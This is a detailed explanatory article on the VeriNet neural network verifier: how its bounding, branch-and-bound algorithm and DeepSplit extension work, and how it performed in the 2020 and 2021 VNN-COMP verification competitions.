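# VeriNet in the 2020 and 2021 Verification of Neural Networks Competitions

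## What VeriNet does and how it works

VeriNet is a program that tries to prove that a neural network behaves as specified for every input in a given range, or to find an input for which it does not. Patrick Henriksen and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London developed it from Henriksen's master's thesis. It was entered in the first two International Verification of Neural Networks Competitions (VNN-COMP), where research teams try their programs on a shared set of problems. The call for participation described the 2020 event as a friendly competition without rankings, meant mainly to share and standardise test problems, and each team ran its own program. In 2021 the organisers ran every program themselves, and VeriNet placed second of twelve, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021).

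### The verification problem

People usually judge an image classifier by counting its mistakes on a set of test images. This doesn't cover untested images, and a very small change to an image can alter its classification. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, the thesis that introduced VeriNet, Henriksen (2019) shows a handwritten 8 that a network classifies correctly, and the same 8 with faint noise found by VeriNet, which the network classifies as a 6. Henriksen had to multiply the noise by ten to make it visible on the page.

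Neural network verification means proving that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set, or finding an input for which it fails. The most studied condition is local robustness, which means that no change to an input within a set bound alters the network's classification. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers. A network f turns these into ten scores, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. Suppose each pixel of one image can vary between a lower and an upper limit, such as its original value plus or minus some small ε, and let c be the correct digit. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, a 2020 conference paper by Henriksen and Lomuscio with the same title as the thesis, defines the network as safe if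 f(x)_c > f(x)_t for every image x within the limits and every wrong digit t. An image within the limits with f(x)_c ≤ f(x)_t for some t is a counterexample. Checking every image individually is infeasible, because even three possible values per pixel would give 3^784 images.

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every problem of its class. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always returned "undecided" would be sound. But completeness takes time, and when VeriNet appeared, incomplete verifiers could generally handle larger networks.

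Activation functions make verification difficult. Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function to each sum, often the ReLU, max(0, z). Without activation functions, the whole network would be one linear function. A linear-programming solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of linear inequalities or shows that there are none, could then settle the question directly. Some complete verifiers give a solver every ReLU, each with a yes-or-no variable for whether its input is positive, but the computation this requires grows quickly. VeriNet first computes bounds on the network's outputs, so the solver never has to handle each hidden node.

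### The algorithm

VeriNet builds on Neurify, a verifier that Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2018. Like Neurify, it starts with symbolic interval propagation: it carries linear bounds, written in terms of the network's inputs, forward layer by layer to the output. A ReLU gets in the way of this when its input z can fall on either side of zero, say anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0. VeriNet then encloses the function between two straight lines, a linear relaxation:

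- lower line: z·u/(u − l)
- upper line: (z − l)·u/(u − l)

The lines are parallel, with a vertical gap of −l·u/(u − l) between them. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no relaxation, because it either always outputs its input unchanged or always outputs zero.

VeriNet uses an error-based method that keeps one equation per node rather than separate lower and upper equations. The equation gives the node's input if every earlier ReLU were on its lower line. VeriNet also stores a row of numbers for the node, one for each earlier relaxed node, recording how much this value would change if that earlier node were on its upper line instead. The rows for a layer make up its error matrix. For a node's upper bound, VeriNet maximises the equation over the allowed inputs and adds the positive errors; for the lower bound, it minimises the equation and adds the negative ones. These bounds are the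 l and u in the node's own relaxation, and the gap between that relaxation's two lines becomes a new column in the matrix.

Henriksen shows the benefit of the error-based version on a network with three ReLUs. Node A takes a single input between −1 and 1. Node B receives A's output, node C receives A's output times −1, and the network adds B and C. With two equations per node, the output bounds are −1/4 and 5/4. The upper bound uses A's upper line to compute B and its lower line to compute C, but A cannot be on both lines at once. In the error-based version, A's error enters B with a plus sign and C with a minus sign, so the two partly cancel at the output. This tightens the bounds to −1/6 and 1, compared with a true range of 0 to 1.

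Once it has bounds on the outputs, VeriNet checks the wrong classes one at a time. For each class t, it uses the linear-programming solver to search for an allowed input at which the upper bound on f(x)_t − f(x)_c is zero or more. The bound is never below the true difference, so if no such input exists, there is no counterexample for t. If the solver rules out every wrong class (nine for a digit classifier), the property holds and VeriNet stops. Henriksen also tried a single mixed-integer program covering all the classes. Solving it once took somewhat less time than the separate calls, but separate calls let VeriNet permanently drop each class the solver rules out, which made the whole procedure substantially faster.

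If the solver returns an input, VeriNet runs it through the real network. If the network misclassifies the input, it is a counterexample. Otherwise the input is spurious, meaning that it satisfies only the relaxed bounds. Neurify would then split immediately, but VeriNet first searches nearby, because the relaxation roughly follows the network and a real counterexample may be close. Starting from the spurious input, it uses gradient descent to reduce f(x)_c − f(x)_t, and after each step it moves any pixel outside its limits back within them. The 2019 version took at most five fairly large steps, and only at every fifth level of branching, since the search cannot help prove a property that holds.

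When the search fails too, VeriNet splits a node. It picks one ReLU and treats the problem as two cases, one where the ReLU's input is at most zero and one where it is at least zero. The ReLU is exactly linear in each, so its error disappears. VeriNet then repeats the procedure in both branches, recomputing bounds only for the layers after the split, until it has verified every branch, found a counterexample or run out of time. This is branch and bound. Its cost depends heavily on which node goes first, and VeriNet picks the one with the highest impact score:

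s(h) = |T| · |min(E_c,h, 0)| + Σ max(E_t,h, 0), summed over the classes t in T

Here T is the set of wrong classes that the bounds have not yet excluded, and E_c,h and E_t,h are the errors that node h contributes at the outputs for c and t. The score measures how much h loosens the bounds that prevent a proof. The first term is weighted by |T| because raising the lower bound of the right class helps exclude all the wrong ones. Neurify split nodes in the fully connected layers one layer at a time, in order. VeriNet can split nodes in any layer, which Henriksen expected to matter most in convolutional networks, where the early layers are often huge and the later ones small.

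### Why the method is complete for ReLU networks

VeriNet is sound because its bounds enclose everything the network can output and its branches together cover every allowed input, so a property that holds in every branch holds for all of those inputs. It is complete because, once it has split every ReLU, each one is linear in its branch and the bounds are exact. With N ReLUs there are at most 2^N branches, so the procedure must end. For the smallest network in the 2020 paper, which has 48 ReLUs, that limit is about 280 trillion, so the guarantee has little practical use unless a few well-chosen splits settle most problems.

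The same argument does not work for Sigmoid and Tanh, two S-shaped activation functions, because a straight line cannot match a curve on any interval, however short. More splits shrink the gap, but no finite number closes it, so VeriNet may never prove some true properties of such networks. It remains sound because its lines still enclose the function. Henriksen and Lomuscio worked out which upper line leaves the least area between itself and the curve. It is the chord between the curve's endpoints if that chord stays above the curve, and otherwise the tangent at the middle of the interval. If that tangent dips below the curve, the best choice is the tangent that passes through the curve's lower endpoint, which VeriNet approximates with a line that stays above the curve.

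Both proofs assume exact arithmetic, but VeriNet computes with rounded floating-point numbers, so its "safe" results are proven only up to rounding error. Henriksen and Lomuscio state that VeriNet is not sound in this respect, and add that they know of no case in the literature where rounding had affected a robustness result. The standard remedy is to widen every bound by the largest possible rounding error. Henriksen calculated the effect on a network with two layers of 512 nodes. A single matrix operation involves about 200 million multiplications, and worst-case errors of around 10^−8 each would widen the bounds by about 2, which would make many problems unsolvable.

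### A worked example

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and the output

ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The claim is that the output stays below 2.5. (To read this as local robustness, imagine that the output is the score of a wrong class and that the right class always scores 2.5.)

Both ReLUs have inputs between −2 and 2, so their lower line is z/2, their upper line is z/2 + 1, and each has an error of 1. On the lower lines the output is (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2, which equals x1. Adding the two errors gives an upper bound of x1 + 2, which is at most 3. Plain interval arithmetic would have given 4, because it doesn't account for x2 cancelling. Since 3 is more than 2.5, the claim is undecided.

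The solver now looks for an allowed input with x1 + 2 ≥ 2.5. Suppose it returns (1, 0). The real output there is 1 + 1 = 2, so the candidate is spurious. The local search also fails to find a counterexample, because the output around (1, 0) equals 2·x1, so the gradient pushes x1 above 1 and VeriNet sets it back to 1. Both nodes have the same impact score, and VeriNet splits the first.

| Case | Upper bound on the output | Largest value | Result |
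| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 | undecided |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | verified |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | (3·x1 + x2)/2 + 1 | 3 | undecided |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | verified |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | verified |

In the negative branch, the first ReLU outputs zero, so only the second is still relaxed. In the positive branch, the bound peaks at (1, 1), another spurious candidate with a real output of 2, so VeriNet must split the second node. Both formulas are then exact, and the claim holds. The proof took three final cases instead of a possible four because the negative branch needed no second split.

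### What changed for 2021

Henriksen had already pointed out a weakness of the impact score in the thesis. The score counts only the direct effect of a split, which is the error it removes from the output. Splitting an early node also narrows the ranges of later nodes, which tightens their relaxations, so the score undervalues early nodes. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) added this indirect effect to the score.

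The new rule works backwards from the last hidden layer, where nodes have no indirect effect, so their scores are their direct scores. For an earlier node h, VeriNet estimates the share of each later node's error that splitting h would remove. It does this by dividing h's error at the later node by that node's upper bound if the error is positive, or by its lower bound if the error is negative. To get h's score, it multiplies each share by the later node's score and adds the products to h's direct score.

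The two rules give different results on Henriksen's three-node network. When the aim is to lower the upper bound on the network's output, the direct scores are 1/6 for A and 1/3 each for B and C, so the 2020 rule would split B or C. A's error is 1/2 at B, whose upper bound is 1, and −1/2 at C, whose lower bound is −1. A's estimated share of each node's score is therefore one half, which raises A's score to 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2, the highest of the three. Splitting A is the better choice here because fixing the sign of its input also fixes how B and C behave, so the network becomes linear in each branch.

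The DeepSplit paper also changed the linear programs. In the 2020 version, the constraints specifying which side of zero a split node was on each allowed for the worst case separately, so the same relaxed node could sit on its upper line in one constraint and on its lower line in another. The new encoding gives each relaxed node a variable between 0 and 1 for its position between the lines and uses that variable in all the constraints, so the solver finds fewer spurious candidates. Henriksen and Lomuscio also added a second form of propagation, which substitutes backwards from each layer to the inputs and often gives tighter bounds. From the second round of branching on, VeriNet runs both forms and keeps the better bound for each node. In their own tests, the combined changes made VeriNet faster by one to two orders of magnitude on most networks.

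DeepSplit also widened the range of problems by accepting any output condition made of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". These include the properties of ACAS Xu, a widely used set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One such property is that a certain output is never the lowest, which the 2020 method could not express. For networks with few inputs, the new rule can also split an input's range instead of a ReLU, but only to a set depth, so that VeriNet still reaches every ReLU eventually and stays complete.

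According to Bak and colleagues, the 2021 competition version of VeriNet included the whole DeepSplit method. It also handled max and average pooling, which condense neighbouring values into one, as well as reshaping, cropping and transposing. Support for residual connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, was new too; Henriksen had left them out of the thesis. The Xpress solver, which required a licence for large networks, replaced Gurobi, the commercial solver used in the 2020 version.

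## Tests run by the tools' own authors: the early papers and the 2020 competition

Henriksen and Lomuscio made the earliest measurements of VeriNet's speed, and they chose the networks, the rival programs and the computers. In the 2020 competition, each team likewise tested its own program. Such results can be accurate and still favor a tool, because its developers know how to tune it and rarely know the rival programs as well.

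### The 2020 paper

Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet mainly with Neurify, the verifier it builds on. They took three fully connected MNIST networks from the Neurify paper, with 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLUs, and let every pixel vary by up to 1, 2, 5, 10 or 15 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. They used 100 images for each combination of network and range, except for the three widest ranges on the largest network, where they used 50, for a total of 1,350 problems. Both programs ran on the same 10-core workstation, with a limit of one hour per problem.

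Of these properties, 810 turned out to be true and 453 false. Both programs ran out of time on another 81. Henriksen and Lomuscio left out the remaining six because Neurify kept running past the time limit.

VeriNet's largest gain over Neurify was on the false properties. It found every counterexample in under a second, while Neurify ran out of time on several. With each timeout counted as 3,600 seconds, Neurify's total time on these problems was 4,068 times VeriNet's. A single timeout adds an hour to Neurify's total, so the ratio is a poor guide to the speedup on a typical problem. VeriNet had to branch on only one of the 453 problems, so Henriksen and Lomuscio credit almost all of the gain to the local search for counterexamples.

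On most of the true properties that required branching, where local search does not help, VeriNet was still about ten times faster. Henriksen and Lomuscio attribute this to how it chooses which node to split. That is plausible, but they did not test the splitting rule separately from the rest of the program. They also tried Marabou, a verifier developed mainly at Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, on the smallest network. It did worse than both other verifiers, even for small pixel changes, though they give no figures and note that Marabou is not optimised for inputs with so many dimensions.

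The next test used a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and 50 images for each range, on an 8-core machine.

| Largest pixel change | VeriNet: verified / falsified / undecided | Neurify: verified / falsified / undecided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49 / 1 / 0 | 49 / 1 / 0 |
| 2 | 49 / 1 / 0 | 49 / 1 / 0 |
| 5 | 42 / 2 / 6 | 37 / 2 / 11 |
| 10 | 1 / 6 / 43 | 1 / 4 / 45 |
| 15 | 0 / 19 / 31 | 0 / 12 / 38 |

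VeriNet proved more than Neurify only at a change of 5. At 10 and 15 neither program could prove much, and VeriNet's lead came entirely from finding more counterexamples, 25 against 16. Neurify skipped the convolutional layers when splitting, so it was not complete on this network and stopped without an answer on the problems it could not settle. Henriksen and Lomuscio had also found a bug in Neurify that could have produced wrong answers on convolutional networks. They told Neurify's author and fixed the bug "to the best of our ability", and the Neurify results here come from their patched version.

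The largest network in the paper has 56,384 ReLUs and classifies CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 85.56% accuracy. Henriksen and Lomuscio believed that no complete method had verified a larger one. Neither Neurify nor Marabou could handle it, so only VeriNet was tested, and the pixel changes had to be much smaller. VeriNet tried 50 images at each size of change and verified 49 at 0.05, 43 at 0.1 and 37 at 0.2. At 0.5 it verified none, falsified 13 and left 37 undecided.

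Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with DeepPoly on Sigmoid and Tanh networks with 3,000 hidden nodes each. DeepPoly is a fast incomplete method in the ERAN toolkit from ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois. It does not look for counterexamples, so they counted only proofs. VeriNet produced considerably more proofs, which they write is most likely due to its tighter relaxations. But VeriNet's proofs carry a weaker guarantee because, unlike DeepPoly's, they do not allow for rounding error.

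### The 2020 competition

Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University sent out the call for participation in VNN-COMP in February 2020. Its purpose was to share test problems and find out which methods worked best on which problems. The call mentioned a possible award for the best results, depending on sponsorship, but the competition had no winner.

*Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, 2020) lists 18 teams that planned, before the pandemic, to take part in the 2020 competition. Eight did: ERAN, MIPVerify, nnenum, NNV, OVAL, PeregriNN, Venus and VeriNet. Marabou was on the list but did not compete, and neither did alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the 2021 competition. The 2020 competition therefore offers no comparison between VeriNet and either of them.

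Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, describe five benchmarks in three categories:

- fully connected ReLU networks: ACAS Xu and MNIST
- fully connected Sigmoid and Tanh networks: MNIST
- convolutional networks: MNIST and CIFAR-10

Only one team entered all five, and teams entered three on average. The teams' computers had from 4 to 40 processors and from 16 to 756 GB of memory, so Brix and colleagues consider the results not comparable.

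They also write that every team used only ordinary processors (CPUs) in 2020. This is probably wrong about OVAL, the University of Oxford's entry. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), a paper on a later verifier, describes OVAL's bounding method as running on graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once. Henriksen and Lomuscio excluded OVAL from their DeepSplit tests because it made considerable use of GPUs. If OVAL also used GPUs in the competition, the differences in hardware were even larger than the processor counts suggest.

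The organisers released the full 2020 report only on Overleaf, a website for writing shared documents, and VNN-COMP still listed it there in 2025. Later papers reproduced parts of its tables, but these include VeriNet's results only for CIFAR-10. VeriNet probably did not enter the ACAS Xu benchmark. Its 2020 method could not express the benchmark's properties, and Bak reports that only six tools submitted results on the 186 problems.

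The CIFAR-10 results come from *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), a paper by researchers behind OVAL. They cover two convolutional networks, with about 17,000 and 49,000 ReLUs, both trained to resist small changes to the image. Each pixel could vary by 2/255 of its full range on one network and by 8/255 on the other. The problems came from the first 100 test images, excluding those the network misclassified, and each tool had five minutes per problem. The table shows the number of problems solved, calculated from the published timeout rates.

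| Tool | Computer | Solved at 2/255 (of 82) | Solved at 8/255 (of 56) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriNet | 8-core desktop, 3.6 GHz | 63 | 37 |
| ERAN | 10-core desktop | 59 | 33 |
| nnenum | 40-core cloud server, 2.4 GHz | 58 | 34 |

The paper also gives average running times, but it counts every timeout as a full hour. Without the timeouts, VeriNet averages about 15 seconds per solved problem on the first network and 6 on the second, compared with 39 and 28 for nnenum and 177 and 108 for ERAN. These averages are only a rough guide, because the tools may have solved different problems. The paper's new verifier failed on only 12 of the 138 problems, but it had an hour for each and ran on a GPU.

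*Beta-CROWN* also quotes competition results for three smaller CIFAR-10 networks, but only those of OVAL and ERAN, so these results don't help in judging VeriNet.

In its own account of the competition, SAIL, the Imperial research group behind VeriNet, stated that VeriNet and Venus, its other entry, were both "among the top-performing in several benchmarks", but did not name the benchmarks. The CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with this. VeriNet came first there with the fewest processors of the three tools, although its lead was only eight problems out of 138 and cores in different machines are not equivalent. Other teams described their results in similar terms. On nnenum's project page, Bak calls it the only tool to verify all the ACAS Xu benchmarks and one of the best on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

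Imperial's group also supplied the three fully connected MNIST networks used in the competition. This may have helped VeriNet and Venus, because their developers could have worked with these networks for longer than anyone else. Under the published timetable, every team was to receive the benchmarks by the end of April, two months before results were due, which would have somewhat limited any advantage.

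### The 2020 tools on one computer

For the DeepSplit paper, Henriksen and Lomuscio eliminated differences in hardware by running their new version of VeriNet and several of the 2020 tools on a single 12-core workstation, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. They chose the CPU-based tools that, by their reading, had finished in the top three of at least one category, although the organisers had issued no ranking. These were Venus, nnenum, ERAN and the 2020 version of VeriNet, and they added Marabou. They tested the tools on networks from the competition: the three fully connected MNIST networks, two convolutional MNIST networks and the two CIFAR-10 networks above.

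To compare the speed of two tools, Henriksen and Lomuscio added up each tool's times on its fastest problems, counting only as many problems as the less successful tool had solved. If one tool solved 200 problems and the other 150, they would compare the total times for each tool's 150 fastest. The two sets could contain different problems, so the speed-up is not an average over shared problems.

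By this measure, DeepSplit was 90 times faster than the old VeriNet and 157 times faster than nnenum on the fully connected networks, but it solved few additional problems. It verified 109 properties, compared with 107 for nnenum, and falsified 68, compared with 66 for the old VeriNet.

DeepSplit's speed-ups were smaller on the convolutional networks, at 12.3 times over the old VeriNet and 7.4 times over nnenum, but it verified 240 properties, compared with the old VeriNet's 188. Both falsified 42. ERAN's complete mode verified more, 251, but it was among the slowest tools and falsified only three. ERAN could probably have falsified more, because its competition entry included a gradient-based search for counterexamples. Henriksen and Lomuscio could not find the code for that version, so they used the default settings.

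They also tested which of DeepSplit's changes mattered, by switching them off one at a time on the two-layer MNIST network.

| Version | Problems solved | Time (seconds) | Mean number of branches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All changes on | 75 | 31.6 | 8,643 |
| Old encoding of splits in the linear program | 75 | 184.7 | 82,966 |
| No indirect effect in the splitting score | 75 | 429.9 | 174,040 |
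| No backward substitution | 72 | 5,568.3 | 1,470,569 |

The indirect effect, the paper's main idea, made VeriNet almost 14 times faster on this network. Backward substitution, which Henriksen and Lomuscio took from the DeepPoly method, made it about 176 times faster. VeriNet had outperformed DeepPoly on Sigmoid and Tanh networks the year before.

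## The 2021 competition: every tool run by the organisers

In 2020 each team tested its own tool on its own hardware. In 2021 the organisers, Stanley Bak, Changliu Liu and Taylor Johnson, ran all twelve tools on rented Amazon machines. The teams submitted their tools by the end of June. The organisers spent two weeks running them and presented the results at a workshop on 19 July.

The competition used two standard file formats, ONNX for networks and VNNLIB for properties. A VNNLIB file describes a counterexample, so a tool verifies the property by showing that no input fits the description. Each team supplied scripts that installed its tool and ran it on one instance, which consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark was a set of related instances with a total time limit of six hours.

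Teams could choose between two machines, each costing about $3 an hour. Brix and colleagues describe one with 48 virtual processors, 384 GB of memory and no GPU, and another with a GPU but only 8 virtual processors and 61 GB of memory. VeriNet ran on the machine without a GPU.

Each team still chose the settings for its own tool and could tune them on sample instances of each benchmark. To limit this, the organisers encouraged those proposing benchmarks to supply scripts that generated new random instances for the final run. The organisers also sent each team its results to check, and sometimes reran a benchmark afterwards. All three organisers had their own tools in the competition, and these finished eighth, ninth and tenth.

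### Scoring

For each instance, a tool could receive:

- 10 points for proving the property or finding a counterexample
- 1 point for a counterexample that random tests or a simple attack could also find
- −100 points for a wrong answer

The fastest tool on a solved instance received a time bonus of two points, and the second fastest received one point. The organisers counted any time below one second as one second and treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal, so several tools could share the full bonus.

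Before comparing times, the organisers subtracted each tool's start-up overhead, measured on trivial networks. This was 2.2 seconds for VeriNet and 6.1 seconds for alpha-beta-CROWN, the eventual winner. Without the correction, start-up time would have decided many of the bonuses, since some tools solved easy instances in under a second.

The VNN-COMP results repository includes a scoring example from ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Bak's tool nnenum proved one property in 7.4 seconds, or 6.4 without its overhead, and received 12 points. Venus took 10.5 seconds and received 11. VeriNet took 41.1 seconds and received 10, as did OVAL and alpha-beta-CROWN, which each took more than a minute.

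For each benchmark, the organisers then added up each tool's points and divided the sum by the best tool's total, so the best tool always scored 100%. A negative total counted as zero. The overall score was the sum of these percentages over eight benchmarks, so a benchmark with 30 instances had the same weight as one with 186.

For example, on the mnistfc benchmark, which has 90 instances on fully connected MNIST networks, VeriNet verified 39 properties and falsified 21, for 600 points. It was the fastest tool on 57 of them, which added 114 points, and two second places brought its total to 716. Alpha-beta-CROWN had the highest total, 772, so VeriNet scored 716/772, or 92.7%.

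### Conflicting answers

Tools did not have to submit their counterexamples, so when they disagreed about whether a property held, the organisers had no direct way to tell which was right. Bak and colleagues considered two rules. Under majority voting, the more common answer counts as correct. Under the "odd-one-out" rule, an answer counts as wrong only if a single tool disagrees with all the others. If only two tools answered and they disagree, or if several tools gave each answer, the instance is ignored.

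The published benchmark scores use the odd-one-out rule, although Brix and colleagues later described the method as a majority vote. The organisers judged 26 of Marabou's answers wrong, 14 of Debona's, 12 of NNV's, five of NV.jl's and one of Venus's. They judged none of the answers from VeriNet or the other three leading tools to be wrong.

Bak and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that disagreed with the rest may have been right. A wrong answer could also go unpenalised if no other tool solved the instance or if several tools made the same mistake. VeriNet's clean record is therefore good evidence against frequent errors, but it does not show that every proof was correct.

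### Overall results

Bak and colleagues published two sets of scores. The first uses one overhead for each tool, and the second uses separate overheads for running with and without a GPU.

| Tool | Score with one overhead | Score with separate overheads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 779.2 | 779.7 |
| VeriNet | 701.2 | 705.0 |
| ERAN | 581.1 | 643.4 |
| OVAL | 582.0 | 581.8 |
| Marabou | 335.3 | 339.0 |
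| Debona | 201.9 | 201.9 |

The other six tools scored below 190.

ERAN and OVAL shared third place because their order depended on the scoring method. ERAN took 7.1 seconds to start when it used the GPU and 3.7 seconds on the two benchmarks where it did not. The organisers originally subtracted the smaller figure everywhere, so ERAN's times on the GPU benchmarks were about 3.4 seconds too long and it missed time bonuses. Correcting this moved ERAN from 0.9 points behind OVAL to 61.6 ahead. When a single startup time was subtracted everywhere, the rule for conflicting answers could also change their order. VeriNet was well ahead of both tools with either method of subtracting startup time.

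### The nine benchmarks

A ninth benchmark, cifar2020, did not count towards the overall score. For each benchmark, the table shows how many instances VeriNet and alpha-beta-CROWN solved, along with VeriNet's score and place with separate overheads.

| Benchmark | What it tests | VeriNet solved | alpha-beta-CROWN solved | VeriNet's score | VeriNet's place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| acasxu | Collision avoidance, small ReLU networks | 185 | 185 | 97.0% | 2nd |
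| cifar10_resnet | Photographs, residual connections | 48 | 58 | 88.0% | 2nd |
| eran | Digits, one ReLU and one Sigmoid network | 49 | 61 | 87.8% | 2nd |
| marabou-cifar10 | Photographs, one chosen wrong class per image | 52 | 53 | 86.9% | 4th |
| mnistfc | Digits, fully connected ReLU networks | 60 | 70 | 92.7% | 2nd |
| nn4sys | Database indexing, very large sparse networks | 71 | 75 | 81.9% | 2nd |
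| oval21 | Photographs, pixel changes chosen to be hard | 13 | 14 | 88.4% | 3rd |
| verivital | Digits, max and average pooling | 58 | 60 | 82.4% | 4th |
| cifar2020 (unscored) | Photographs, two networks from 2020 and a larger one | 181 | 190 | 82.5% | 3rd |

VeriNet did not win any of the eight scored benchmarks. Alpha-beta-CROWN won six, nnenum won acasxu, and OVAL won oval21 and cifar2020. On oval21, VeriNet missed second place by one point, with 145 to alpha-beta-CROWN's 146.

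The benchmarks differed greatly in difficulty. Four tools solved 185 of the 186 acasxu instances, so time bonuses alone decided their order. OVAL's team deliberately made oval21 hard. For each image, they searched for the largest pixel change at which a standard attack still failed and the smallest at which a simple bounding method could no longer prove robustness. They then set the allowed change two-thirds of the way from the lower value to the higher. VeriNet solved 13 of the 30 resulting instances.

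The benchmarks also differed in how much they rewarded proofs. VeriNet solved 52 instances on marabou-cifar10, all by finding counterexamples. On cifar10_resnet, alpha-beta-CROWN's team had excluded every image on which a strong attack succeeded, and no tool found a counterexample.

### Why VeriNet came second

The scoring rewarded tools that could handle every kind of network. Although nnenum won acasxu, it had results on only two other scored benchmarks and finished eighth. Only alpha-beta-CROWN, VeriNet and ERAN had results on all nine scored benchmarks. VeriNet's lowest score was 81.9%, whereas ERAN scored 52.4% on oval21.

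OVAL skipped cifar10_resnet, probably because its published code accepts only a plain chain of layers, which rules out residual connections. Without this benchmark, VeriNet would still lead by 617.0 to 581.8. OVAL also didn't support Sigmoid networks, which made up half of the eran benchmark. If eran were removed as well, OVAL would lead by 544.9 to 529.2. VeriNet's lead therefore came from supporting a wider range of networks.

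Alpha-beta-CROWN beat VeriNet mainly by solving more instances. VeriNet was fastest more often than alpha-beta-CROWN on cifar10_resnet (29 instances to 12), eran (49 to 26) and mnistfc (57 to 35). But alpha-beta-CROWN solved 10 to 12 more instances on each, and a solved instance usually earned 10 points, while being fastest added 2. Without time bonuses, alpha-beta-CROWN would have scored 800, VeriNet about 731, ERAN about 669 and OVAL about 594, leaving the order of the top four unchanged.

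Part of the difference probably comes from how the two tools compute bounds. Alpha-beta-CROWN used gradient ascent to optimise the bounds on both the hidden layers and the output, whereas VeriNet computed its relaxation lines from a fixed formula. For some networks, alpha-beta-CROWN also used a mixed-integer solver to tighten the bounds on hidden nodes, and its team lists mnistfc and eran among the benchmarks that needed the solver. The competition did not test these features separately, so their share of the lead is unknown.

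VeriNet placed fourth on two benchmarks because it ran more slowly. On verivital it solved 58 instances, as many as OVAL and ERAN, but received no time bonuses. OVAL was fastest on 57 and finished with 694 points to VeriNet's 580. On marabou-cifar10, VeriNet and ERAN each solved 52 instances, but ERAN was fastest on 51 and VeriNet on 16.

The three tools ahead of VeriNet on these benchmarks were the others in the top four, and all three ran on the GPU machine. The GPU did not always make them faster than VeriNet, since VeriNet was the fastest tool more often than any of them on acasxu, eran and mnistfc, which use fairly small fully connected networks.

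VeriNet's machine had no GPU, but it had six times as many virtual processors as the GPU machine, which was some compensation. The ERAN team reported that the GPU machine's weaker processors held their tool back, and alpha-beta-CROWN's developers also described them as weak. The competition compared tools at roughly equal cost, so its results don't show how VeriNet would have done on the same machine as the others.

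Rounding error also complicates the speed comparison with ERAN. ERAN's arithmetic allows for it until the linear-programming solver takes over, and Bak and colleagues say such arithmetic can be up to 64 times slower than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. VeriNet does not allow for rounding error, but the scoring gave both tools' proofs the same number of points.

### The change in the mnistfc result

The full report, which the organisers published at the end of August, ranks VeriNet second on the mnistfc benchmark. SAIL's July 2021 announcement, *Verinet wins the Second Highest Score Award*, had named it the winner of that benchmark. VeriNet's team had proposed mnistfc, reusing the three networks that Imperial supplied in 2020.

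The announcement matches what the organisers awarded. *2021 VNN-COMP Award* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021), the certificate they gave alpha-beta-CROWN on 19 July, lists five benchmark wins, and mnistfc is not among them. The August report lists the same five wins plus mnistfc, so the mnistfc result seems to have changed after the presentation.

The VNN-COMP repository lists two scoring changes made in that period. One is the separate overhead for ERAN, which cannot be why the winner changed. Shorter times for ERAN could only take bonuses away from other tools, so alpha-beta-CROWN would have had at least 772 points without this change. VeriNet solved 60 instances, so it could have reached at most 720 points even with the full time bonus on each.

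In the other change, all mnistfc results from RPM, a Stanford tool, were removed after the competition because of a bug in how it read the property files. This could explain the reversal. If alpha-beta-CROWN and RPM were the only tools to answer an instance and they disagreed, the organisers would have ignored the instance, and alpha-beta-CROWN would have missed out on 12 points. Five such cases would have put VeriNet first. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved ten more properties than any other tool on mnistfc, so it probably solved several instances that no other tool did. But this explanation is an inference, as neither the repository nor the report mentions a change of winner.

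Tools did not always do well on the benchmarks their own teams had proposed. OVAL and alpha-beta-CROWN won theirs, but ERAN came third on eran and Marabou fifth on marabou-cifar10.

### Debona, a fork of VeriNet

Christopher Brix and Thomas Noll of RWTH Aachen University made Debona, which came sixth, by modifying a copy of VeriNet. Both programs enclose a ReLU between two lines. VeriNet's lines are parallel, so the lower one can fall well below zero even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Debona chooses the lower line separately, using zero when the input's range extends further below zero than above it, and the input itself otherwise.

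Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between −3 and 1. VeriNet's lower line is z/4, which falls to −3/4 at the left end, and the area between its two lines is 3. Debona's lower line is zero, which reduces the area to 2. The new line is looser when z is positive. At z = 1, for example, it gives 0 where VeriNet's gives 1/4.

*Debona* (Brix and Noll, 2020) first tested this idea in a program based on Neurify. Separate bounds take more work to compute, because the program has to trace each node back through the network to the inputs. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of layers, rather than linearly as with Neurify's parallel bounds. The tighter bounds still saved time overall, cutting the average running time on six fully connected MNIST networks by 18% to 87%, on top of the savings from more efficient code.

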